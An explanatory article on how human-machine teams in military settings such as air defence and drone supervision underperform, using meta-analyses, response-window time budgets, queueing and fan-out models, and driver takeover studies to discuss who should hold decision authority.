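# How Human-Machine Teams Fail in Military Decisions: Response Windows, Oscillation and Decision Authority

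## Human-machine teams and how they can do worse than one member alone

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and an automated system that share a task and jointly affect its outcome. Armed forces use such teams to sort radar tracks, find targets in drone footage, steer uncrewed aircraft and fire defensive missiles. The team often does no better than one of its members would alone, although it is meant to combine the person's judgement with the machine's speed. The person may answer too late to help, or the person and an algorithm may keep correcting the same error until their corrections work against each other. Because of both failures, planners have to settle whose choice takes effect when human and machine disagree, or when one of them gives no answer, before the equipment goes into service.

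*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies study of military uses, counts people and machines as a team only if they are interdependent. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map but does not form a team with them, because neither has capabilities that the soldier must coordinate with. The machine does not need a physical form. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) urge the Pentagon to count software, such as a program that tags objects in imagery, alongside drones and robots. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* has a narrower subject, formations that mix soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" because it promises a partner that designers cannot deliver. The National Academies' committee kept the word but rejected the idea that teammates must have equal authority.

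### Decision authority and the loop

Decision authority is the right to make the choice that takes effect when human and machine disagree or one is silent. For example, an air-defence battery's software may classify a fast-closing object as a missile while the officer on duty believes it is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Whichever of them determines whether the battery launches or holds fire has decision authority, regardless of who is formally in command.

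Under human approval, the machine acts only after a person approves. For example, the software proposes a launch and waits for the officer to press a key. Under human veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. For example, the screen counts down from fifteen seconds, and the missile launches at zero unless the officer cancels. Under full delegation, no person decides on individual engagements. For example, a ship's captain switches a close-in gun to automatic, and it then fires at anything whose speed and heading fall within preset limits.

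Approval and veto differ in the default action, which is what the system does if the human gives no answer. If an officer freezes, a system that needs approval lets a real missile through, while one that fires unless vetoed may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Military writers usually describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop watches and can interrupt, and a human out of the loop can do neither. These terms are used loosely. A commentary in War on the Rocks explains "in the loop" as supervision of AI outcomes, which fits a person on the loop at least as well. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* uses the same phrase for a decision that remains the commander's own. Psychologists use "out-of-the-loop problem" to mean the loss of awareness and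 readiness in a person who watches automation instead of doing the task. Someone whose approval is formally required can therefore still be out of the loop in this sense. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases.

Three positions are too coarse for most design work. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer acts without regard to the human. At three successive levels around the middle, the computer suggests one option, carries it out if the human approves, or allows the human a limited time to veto it before acting. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to four functions: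 gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Under this scheme, a missile battery can be highly automated in tracking and classification but barely automated in the decision to fire. According to the National Academies, later readers wrongly took the levels to imply a contest for control between human and machine. In supervisory control, a related idea of Sheridan's, the person sets the goals, monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong.

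### The better member as the benchmark

A team is suboptimal when it does worse than its better member would do alone, that is, when T < max(H, M), where H, M and T are the performance of the human alone, the machine alone and the team. Improving on the human requires only T > H, which is an easier test.

An experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues shows how much the two tests can differ. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with a program's advice. The program alone scored 73%, so the team did better than people alone but worse than the program. A buyer who saw only the first two figures would miss this. On bird photographs, with the same interface and an equally accurate program, the team scored 90%, better than people alone (81%) or the program alone (73%).

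In some settings, improving on the human alone is still the right test. If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the machine cannot be used alone, so its solo score has limited relevance. Comparing the team with its better member also assumes that somebody knows in advance which member is better. That is easy to measure in a laboratory, but it may be uncertain in a war against an adversary who is trying to deceive the sensors.

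### What the experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

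Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g to put accuracy rates, error counts and quality ratings on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average effect for teams compared with their better member alone was -0.23, with a 95% interval from -0.39 to -0.07. On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 2.3 points below the better member, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 3.9 points.

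On average, the same teams beat humans alone by 0.64 and their weaker member by a wide margin (1.14), but fell short of their better member. Results varied widely. Among 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat its better member in 44%.

Two features of the experiments were associated with large differences in outcome, and one was the type of task. The pooled effect was -0.27 when people chose among options or gave a number, and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text. The second figure is based on only 34 comparisons and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the military decisions discussed here (fire or hold, hostile or friendly) are choices among options.

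Relative skill mattered more. When the human was better alone, the team beat both members, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better alone, the team did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine's advice, while people who are worse at it override good advice and accept bad advice. The experiments did not isolate the cause, so this is a hypothesis, but it fits the results for the reviews and the birds.

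The AI was the better member in about two thirds of the comparisons, which helps explain why the overall average is negative. More important for the question of authority, the human made the final decision after receiving the machine's input in more than 95% of the systems. The result therefore applies to people who take advice and hold decision authority. It doesn't show how the same pairs would have done with a human veto, or with the machine deciding some cases by itself. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, Hemmer and colleagues built a program that kept the images for which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's and passed the rest to the human. The combination reached 84% accuracy, against 75% for the program alone and 67% for the human alone. The average gain across the three experiments was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

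### Newer models, and the distance to military work

Most of the AI in these experiments is now old, and the results by year gave some reason to expect the loss to disappear. The pooled effect was -0.56 for studies from 2020, -0.47 for 2021, and close to zero for 2022 and 2023. Much of the loss came from teams using simple statistical models, while teams with deep-learning systems roughly matched their better member.

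The follow-up does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of studies. Teams again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better member, by 0.35. The 0.35 comes from 171 comparisons in 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers, so I would call this a qualified replication.

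The same three researchers produced both analyses. In the second, AI agents screened the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, nothing in it suggests that better models alone make human-machine teams better.

Another objection is that participants in these studies had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers of the first meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave participants one session of about 30 trials, without practice and without telling them whether they had been right. The estimate was slightly positive (0.12) with such feedback and negative (-0.17) without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so the evidence is tentative. Air-defence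 crews train for far longer than 30 trials, which should help them. But real engagements are rare, and drills may not show a crew how the machine will behave in one.

The tasks also differ greatly from operating a missile battery. Participants classified images, predicted house prices or wrote code, mostly with no hard deadline. Many experiments scored only overall accuracy, so a slow correct answer counted as much as a quick one. If anything, this scoring misses one of the main ways a military team can fail, which is deciding too late.

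Direct military measurements are harder to find. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) warns that if military teams underperform in the same way, the Pentagon will have to choose between letting AI act without oversight and ceding an advantage to less scrupulous adversaries. The warning is conditional and rests on experiments outside combat. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (Wong, Hou and colleagues, July 2025), written for the US Army, set out to examine the difficulties the Army might meet when it pairs soldiers with AI algorithms for specific warfighting tasks, and to recommend ways around them.

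### Two failures and the question of authority

Suppose a ship's software detects a sea-skimming missile and asks an officer to approve an intercept. The response window, the time between the first usable sign of an event and the last moment when acting still helps, is twenty seconds. The officer studies the track and reaches the right conclusion, but presses the key after twenty-five seconds, and the missile hits the ship. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe human and machine as running separate decision loops, possibly at very different speeds, and point out that advice loses its benefit if the operator cannot understand it in time. Deciding faster does not solve the problem if it leads to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking.

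A human-machine team can oscillate even when neither member responds late. Suppose an operator flying a surveillance drone sees it drift left and steers right. The autopilot has sensed the same drift and is also turning right. Together they overshoot, so both steer left and overshoot again. If the video link adds a delay, the operator keeps reacting to a position the drone has already left, and the swings can grow. Either of them alone might have held the course. Larwood and colleagues list a related fault that arises in the machine alone, in which small changes in the input keep flipping its recommendation.

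Much of the literature assumes that a human should hold authority. The National Academies describe general agreement that a person should be in charge of the team, partly because people bear legal and moral responsibility and partly because they work better when they are engaged. Ryseff argues that the human should remain the dominant partner because only people understand what a war is for. These arguments don't show that a person should make the final decision on every radar track, and the team's shortfall of 0.54 where the AI was better alone suggests that requiring this can worsen performance.

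Overall accuracy is also not enough to decide who should have authority. Software might identify more tracks correctly than the officer beside it, but more often mistake an airliner for a bomber. The software would have authority if only correct answers counted, but the harm of shooting down an airliner might justify giving it to the officer instead, provided that the officer can answer before the response window closes.

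## The response window as a time budget

An officer can answer before the response window closes only if six steps all fit within it. Sensors gather enough evidence that something is there (sensing), and software turns that evidence into a track with a classification and a proposed response (computing). The officer sees the alert (noticing), works out what it means (understanding) and chooses what to do (deciding). Then the officer presses a key and the weapon responds (acting).

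Designers of self-managing software use a similar breakdown, a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) added the human's activities to each phase, using emergency-response drones as their example. They point out that people need time to take in what a screen shows, and that a static snapshot is out of date within seconds. So the steps don't always happen in order. An officer who spends fifteen seconds understanding a track may find that it has since turned and have to look again.

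### Four missiles and one officer

In a hypothetical case, a radar detects a missile 90 seconds before impact, and the interceptor must launch at least 25 seconds before impact to meet it. The response window is therefore 65 seconds. The machine needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, classify it and pass on the launch command, which leaves the officer 55. If the officer needs 20 seconds per track, a single missile leaves 35 seconds to spare.

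Now four missiles appear together. The machine processes all four at once, still in 10 seconds, but the officer has to take them one at a time. The officer decides track A at 20 seconds, B at 40, C at 60 and D at 80, so A and B are in time, C is five seconds late and D is 25 seconds late.

A faster computer would do little about this. Even if the machine's 10 seconds shrank to zero, the officer would have 65 seconds, which is enough for C but 15 seconds short for D. Cutting the officer's time per track from 20 seconds to 13 would let the officer finish all four tracks in time with the original machine. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can never save more than the time that part takes, and the officer's part takes 80 of the 90 seconds needed for the four tracks. Better software can still help by reducing the officer's time, for instance with a display that makes a track quicker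 to understand.

### Why the average decision time misleads

The officer won't take exactly 20 seconds every time, so suppose the decision times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This allows no negative times and gives a long tail of slow decisions. With a median of 20 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 0.6, half of all decisions take less than 20 seconds and about two thirds take between 11 and 36. The slow decisions raise the mean to 20 × exp(0.6²/2), or about 24 seconds.

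The mean decision time is well under the 55 seconds available, but some decisions take longer than that. The deadline lies ln(55/20)/0.6 = 1.69 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so the officer is late on about 4.6% of decisions, or one in 22, even with a single missile and nothing else to do.

The officer is more likely to miss the deadline on track B, which looked safe when every decision took 20 seconds. The officer reaches B only after finishing A, so both decisions have to fit into 55 seconds. Together they take 48 seconds on average, but if their times are independent, they take more than 55 seconds in roughly 29% of cases. Consistency can matter as much as speed. An officer with the same median and half the spread (sigma 0.3) would miss the deadline on a single track less than once in a thousand decisions. Both officers would meet a requirement for an average decision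 time under 25 seconds. A useful requirement would state what share of decisions must beat the deadline, and with how many tracks on the screen.

### When tracks keep arriving

A single salvo has a countable number of missiles, but an officer on a long watch faces a stream of tracks, most of them harmless, that arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose a track arrives every 25 seconds on average and the officer needs an average of 20 seconds to decide on it. The officer is then busy 80% of the time. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a mean wait of 80 seconds before the officer looks at a new track.

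The simplest standard model, called M/M/1, has random ("memoryless") arrivals, random service times and one server. Tracks arrive at a rate of λ = 1/25 = 0.04 per second, and a busy officer finishes them at a rate of μ = 1/20 = 0.05 per second. Utilisation, the share of time the officer is busy, is ρ = λ/μ = 0.8. Over a long period, the number of tracks in hand must rise from n to n+1 as often as it falls back, so λ × p(n) = μ × p(n+1), where p(n) is the probability of having n tracks in hand. Each probability is therefore 0.8 times the one before. Since the probabilities must add to 1, p(n) = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the mean number in hand is ρ/(1 − ρ) = 4.

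A new track therefore finds four others ahead of it on average, including the one the officer is working on. Each needs another 20 seconds on average, so the mean wait is ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.8/0.01 = 80 seconds. The decision itself brings the mean total to 100 seconds, and 58% of tracks take longer than the 55 seconds available. The officer is idle a fifth of the time, but these delays still occur because tracks arrive in bunches and the officer can't work on them before they arrive.

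The wait also rises steeply as utilisation approaches 1. With the same 20-second decisions, the wait is 20 seconds at a utilisation of 0.5, 47 seconds at 0.7 and 180 seconds at 0.9.

The model rests on several assumptions, and they err in different directions:

- Tracks arrive independently at a constant average rate. An attacker who wants to swamp the officer will bunch them, which makes the waits longer.
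- Decision times follow an exponential distribution, which varies more than most human performance. If every decision took exactly 20 seconds, the mean wait would be 40 seconds.
- One officer takes tracks strictly in order of arrival. A sensible officer would look at the fastest one first.
- No track leaves the queue undecided. A real missile leaves when it hits something.
- The stream lasts long enough for the queue to settle. Starting from an empty screen, that takes something like half an hour here, so 80 seconds is not a forecast for a five-minute raid.

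The mean wait is longer with the lognormal times from the previous example than with the exponential ones. The lognormal times vary less, but their mean is 24 seconds instead of 20, which raises utilisation to 0.96. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which extends the calculation to any distribution of service times, gives a mean wait of about 390 seconds. A planner who mistook the median for the mean would underestimate the wait by a factor of almost five.

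### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Much of the measured evidence on operator capacity comes from people who control several robots or drones. The usual measure is fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities: neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time a person must spend to get it working again. Each robot demands a share IE/(IE + NT) of the person's attention, and fan-out is the inverse:

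FO = (NT + IE)/IE

A drone that flies for 100 seconds after 20 seconds of instruction has a fan-out of six. But six such drones would keep the person busy 100% of the time, and at that load queues become unmanageable. Fan-out is therefore the maximum fleet size, and a poor choice for anything urgent.

Dan Olsen and Stephen Bart Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004). Eight people at a time raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots each and cash prizes for the fastest. (Earlier volunteers on a flat payment had often not hurried.) Olsen and Wood counted how many robots were moving at any moment. When obstacles covered 35% of the maze, people kept an average of 1.46 robots moving if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 if the robots could bounce off, and 5.11 if the robots could plan a path around the obstacles they saw. When obstacles covered 22%, people kept an average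 of 9.09 of the path-planning robots moving.

The same people with the same controls could handle from one or two robots to nine, depending on the robots and the terrain. Faster robots needed attention more often. Tripling the speed of the simplest type cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, lowered fan-out for every type of robot.

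Olsen and Wood also divide the human's interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. They judge that when there are many robots, entering the command takes only a minor part of the time. If the same is true for an air-defence officer, most of the 20 seconds go on noticing, understanding and deciding, so a better button would save little time. Olsen and Wood could not time these mental parts directly, however. They calculated interaction effort from fan-out and checked whether it stayed constant across robot types, as their equation predicts. It mostly did, but not when fan-out was close to one.

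### The cost of problems nobody has noticed

The original formula assumes that a vehicle gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. They added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

IT is the time the operator spends interacting with the vehicle. WT is the time the vehicle waits while the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. If a drone can fly alone for 300 seconds and needs 60 seconds of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 6 if the drone never has to wait. A 60-second wait lowers the fan-out to 3.5.

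Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, nine of them officers on active duty or in officer training, each supervise four simulated drones sent to destroy enemy air defences. Each person had one of four levels of automated help, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen.

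Once an operator turned to a drone in trouble, solving the problem took 81.5 seconds on average. Drones that queued behind another waited 35.0 seconds, and drones whose problems the operator failed to notice waited 263.7 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted number of drones per operator by between 36% (for the system with the veto) and 67%, depending on the type of automated help. Automating the firing shortened the interactions, but operators still had to notice when a drone was heading into danger or the plan needed changing.

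These numbers are rough because only three people used each level of help, the waits varied enormously, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell also treated inactivity as a sign that the operator hadn't noticed a problem, but an inactive operator might have been thinking. Even so, unnoticed problems took so much more time than queues that any time budget should count them separately. In the missile example, noticing took only part of the officer's 20 seconds, which was an optimistic assumption.

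A later study, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), also found that the two most common fan-out formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. It separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator believes it can, and its model predicts that people will fall further short of the formulas as the two times diverge. For example, an operator who checks a capable drone every ten seconds gains little from its autonomy.

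Designers still use the simple formula to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, estimates that each drone needs its pilot about every 263 seconds and that the optimal fleet is about ten drones. That implies about 26 seconds per interaction and a pilot who is never free. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse above 70% utilisation. Under that limit, the same figures would allow seven drones. *FleetScape* reasonably tested fleets below and above its estimate as well, using five, ten and fifteen drones.

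### One commander and a hundred robots

A field exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seems at first to contradict all of this. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, at an army training site built to resemble a town, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and small drones that searched buildings for a high-value target. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart-rate and other sensor data, and classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload.

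The commander could do this because few decisions concerned a single robot. The team had written the mission plans beforehand, in phases, and the commander launched each phase with one signal. Software could choose robots that were near enough and had the right cameras. Robots planned their own routes, and drones the enemy had "neutralised" flew home by themselves. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. A hundred robots carrying out one plan may demand less attention than four drones that each need a separate decision to fire, so decisions per minute are a better guide to workload than the number of vehicles.

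The evidence for that "yes" is narrow, though. It comes from only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The algorithm was trained on a different supervisory task, and it used a model's estimate of visual workload instead of a measurement. A workload estimate also doesn't show whether the commander caught a given threat in time.

### Overload that feeds on itself

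In the M/M/1 queue the officer works at the same pace however long the queue grows. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (Savla and Frazzoli, 2009) lets the pace depend on how busy the operator has recently been. The operator's recent workload is a number x between 0 (long idle) and 1 (constantly busy), which changes according to dx/dt = (b − x)/τ. Here b is 1 while the operator works and 0 otherwise, and τ determines how long past work affects x. The time per task can be U-shaped in x, so that the operator is slow when under-stimulated, fastest in between and slow again when overworked.

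Under these assumptions, an operator who gets short pauses can complete more tasks than one who works without a break. In *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, Savla and Frazzoli (2012) prove that a simple rule, releasing the next task only when x is below a threshold, can sustain the highest arrival rate possible under any release rule. They also report preliminary evidence that the approach suits human operators. It could be useful for an analyst who reviews drone imagery, but it suits missile defence less well, because every pause uses up part of the response window and a proof that the queue won't grow forever does not guarantee a decision within 55 seconds.

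Experimental support for such lingering effects is mixed. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of drone swarms and asked them which colour of drone had disappeared. After a small drop in swarm size, people tended to report a higher workload than when the size had stayed the same, but their accuracy hardly changed. Large increases in swarm size lowered accuracy. The volunteers only watched, for seconds at a time, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of an hour of overload.

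Mistakes can create a more dangerous loop than fatigue can, because someone has to correct them. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, model a headquarters that sends orders to units in the field. The share of wrong orders rises with workload along an S-shaped curve, and each wrong order results in K new requests to headquarters for decisions. These requests add to the workload, which causes more errors.

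An invented example shows how abruptly this can fail. Suppose half of the orders are wrong when headquarters handles ten decisions per round, the S-curve is fairly steep (b = 1 in their equation), and each wrong order generates 1.5 new requests. With six new tasks per round from above, the total settles at about 6.2. With seven, it rises from 7.0 to 7.5, 7.9, 8.2, 8.8, 10.1, 14.7 and 28.9, and keeps growing. For several rounds the headquarters would look a little busy. In Hubbard and colleagues' larger simulated hierarchies, performance likewise stayed almost level as tasks increased and then collapsed, and the overload spread from one unit to its superiors and on to their other subordinates.

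Hubbard and colleagues intend the model to show tendencies, not to predict how any particular staff will behave, and they acknowledge that evidence for the S-curve in team decisions is scarce. Still, the model gives reason for caution in monitoring, because a currently acceptable error rate may be a poor guide to how much more work a crew can take.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares remedies in the invented missile case, under the same assumptions as before. It covers four tracks that appear together and the steady stream of one track every 25 seconds.

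| Change | Four tracks at once: decided in time | Steady stream: mean wait | Steady stream: decided too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 80 s | 58% |
| Machine needs no time at all | 3 of 4 | 80 s | 52% |
| Second officer, shared queue | 4 of 4 | 4 s | 9% |
| Filter removes half the tracks | both of the 2 left | 13 s | 19% of those left |
| Warning 30 s earlier | 4 of 4 | 80 s | 43% |
| Prepared decisions, 5 s each | 4 of 4 | 1 s | under 0.1% |

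A second officer shortens the wait twentyfold because either of them can take the next track. If each had to watch a fixed half of the sky, the mean wait would be 13 seconds, because one could be overloaded while the other was idle. The calculation leaves out the time the two officers spend talking. Hubbard and colleagues cite an older air-intercept simulation in which operators did better working independently than when their organisation encouraged them to interact. In their own simulation, adding a broker that sent new tasks to the least burdened unit let the organisation handle more work, but it still collapsed suddenly at its new limit.

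Filtering lowers the arrival rate, so it helps with both bursts and long watches, but it may discard a real missile. On the table's figures, it could discard quite a few and still be better than no filter, because without it the officer decides 58% of tracks too late. This holds only until the enemy learns what the filter ignores. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest a gentler version, where the machine changes the type and frequency of its alerts when the human's responses start to slow.

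With earlier warning, the officer can deal with all four missiles in the salvo in time, because each track can wait longer, but the queue and the officer's workload stay the same. Early signs are also often vaguer, so they may take longer to understand. Warnings can add work too. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one group had software that pointed out upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread the load. They concentrated so much on improving the future schedule that they missed present problems, and under the heavier workload their drones queued longer than those of people who had the same timeline without the advice.

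Decisions made in advance do best in the table because the slow thinking happens before the watch. Commanders agree beforehand that the battery will engage anything above a certain speed on a certain heading, so the officer only has to confirm that a track fits the rule. The five-second figure is an assumption, and it holds only for cases that somebody foresaw. An airliner with a broken transponder on an odd heading might also fit the rule, and an officer with five seconds is unlikely to discover that it is an airliner.

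The default action is also decided in advance. Hubbard and colleagues prefer command by negation, their name for a human veto, because subordinates can then carry on when headquarters is too busy to reply. Their model counts wrong orders and workload, but not the harm of firing a missile at the wrong aircraft. A veto keeps the queue from blocking the defence, but in the unaltered stream an officer with 55 seconds to object would still decide too late on 58% of tracks, and the battery would fire on every one of those that the software had marked as hostile.

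## Why human supervisors answer late or approve without checking

The time budget's estimate that an officer needed about 20 seconds per track assumed the officer was already following the situation. A supervisor who has spent hours watching a machine do the work may need much longer. Without that extra time, the supervisor can still meet the deadline by agreeing with the machine without checking, and the log will record a decision made in time.

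### Noticing, catching up and choosing

Suppose software has been sorting harmless tracks for three hours when it requests permission to fire from the officer on watch. The officer has to notice the request, then work out who is in the air, where they are heading and what has changed since the last proper look. Before deciding whether to fire, the officer also has to find out what the software is doing, such as which sensor its classification is based on. Someone who had been sorting the tracks by hand would already know most of what was happening in the air.

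Late answers and unchecked approvals are examples of the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system (software that reasons from stored rules), which then failed. After the failure, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. How much understanding they had lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is a shift from active to passive thinking, in which people read the machine's answers instead of working them out. Boredom, misplaced trust and fading skill can also contribute.

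Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, write that workload can jump from too little to too much when a quiet system suddenly presents a problem. They cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which more automation was associated with worse performance when the automation failed. They also report an argument that middle levels of automation may be the most hazardous, because the machine does the work but a person must watch it constantly. An officer who holds a veto over a missile battery is in the same position.

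Even an alert crew can fail to find out what the machine is doing. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

### How long drivers take to take over

Much of the evidence on sudden handovers comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then call on the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 520 mean or median takeover times, measured from the alert or the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the average as 2.72 seconds, and the individual means ranged from 0.69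 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, looked for correlations across studies and then combined the two approaches in one statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, their hands were empty, they had no visual side task, they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, or the alert was one they could hear or feel. Age had no consistent effect.

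Average takeover times are hard to interpret because they vary with urgency. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who had 3 seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers who had 7 seconds took 3.04 seconds. People seem to take longer when they have more time, so a takeover time partly measures how fast they chose to respond. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the ability to take over from the motivation to do so.

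An average is also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take to respond. In 14 studies that gave both figures, the mean was about 12% above the median, which indicates a long tail of slow responses. If the times follow the lognormal distribution used for the officer's decisions, that ratio implies a spread (sigma) of 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one driver in 15 would then need more than five seconds. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) likewise warns that individual times could be much longer than the means, and that collisions are among the outliers.

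Almost all the studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported, so simulator times may not apply on the road, let alone in a ship's operations room. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles that asked the driver to take over, on average, about half a second before the vehicle left its lane. Few drivers could respond in time, even though the car had formally handed them control.

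### Hands on the wheel, eyes still elsewhere

A person can touch the controls well before understanding the scene. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with no side task put their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Drivers who had been reading, watching videos or doing other tasks took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds to reach the wheel, and they needed at least half a second longer than drivers with no side task to bring the car back to a safe position.

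Some drivers take control before looking at the road. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, between 17.9% and 25.6% of drivers did this when the takeover request came without warning, so for a moment neither the car nor the driver was monitoring the road. The share fell below 2.6% when an earlier message had told drivers to start monitoring.

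Liang and colleagues therefore measure takeover time up to the first conscious input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. They cite findings that people take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Even the first conscious input is an imperfect sign of understanding. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness switched modes and looked up sooner, but awareness added little to explaining their takeover times.

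It is harder to tell from an officer's keypress than from a driver's takeover whether the person understood the situation. Drifting out of the lane can show that a driver took over without understanding it, but an officer who approves a launch without understanding the track presses the same key at the same speed as one who does.

### Meeting the deadline by agreeing

Drivers given less warning tend to respond faster but worse. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven. In another study it cites, drivers' awareness of the situation was best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, so adding more time eventually stops helping.

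Evidence-accumulation models describe the trade between speed and accuracy. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review that considers them the most promising account of how drivers respond. In the simplest version, a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance reaches a threshold for one of two answers. If the thresholds lie at +a and −a, the evidence drifts towards the right answer at rate v and the noise has size s, then:

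error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Suppose a careful officer takes 20 seconds on average to decide and is wrong 5% of the time. If the same officer requires only half as much evidence before deciding, the average time falls to 7 seconds, but the error rate rises to 19%.

A machine's recommendation can also make the officer lean towards one answer before weighing the evidence. Suppose the software classifies 90% of tracks correctly and the hurried officer starts halfway between neutral and agreeing with it. The table compares this officer with one who weighs every track from a neutral start and one who always agrees.

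| Officer | Mean time | Agrees with the machine | Accepts the machine's errors | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, neutral | 20 s | 86% | 5% | 95% |
| Hurried, leaning towards the machine | 4.5 s | 89% | 45% | 90% |
| Agrees with everything | almost none | 100% | 100% | 90% |

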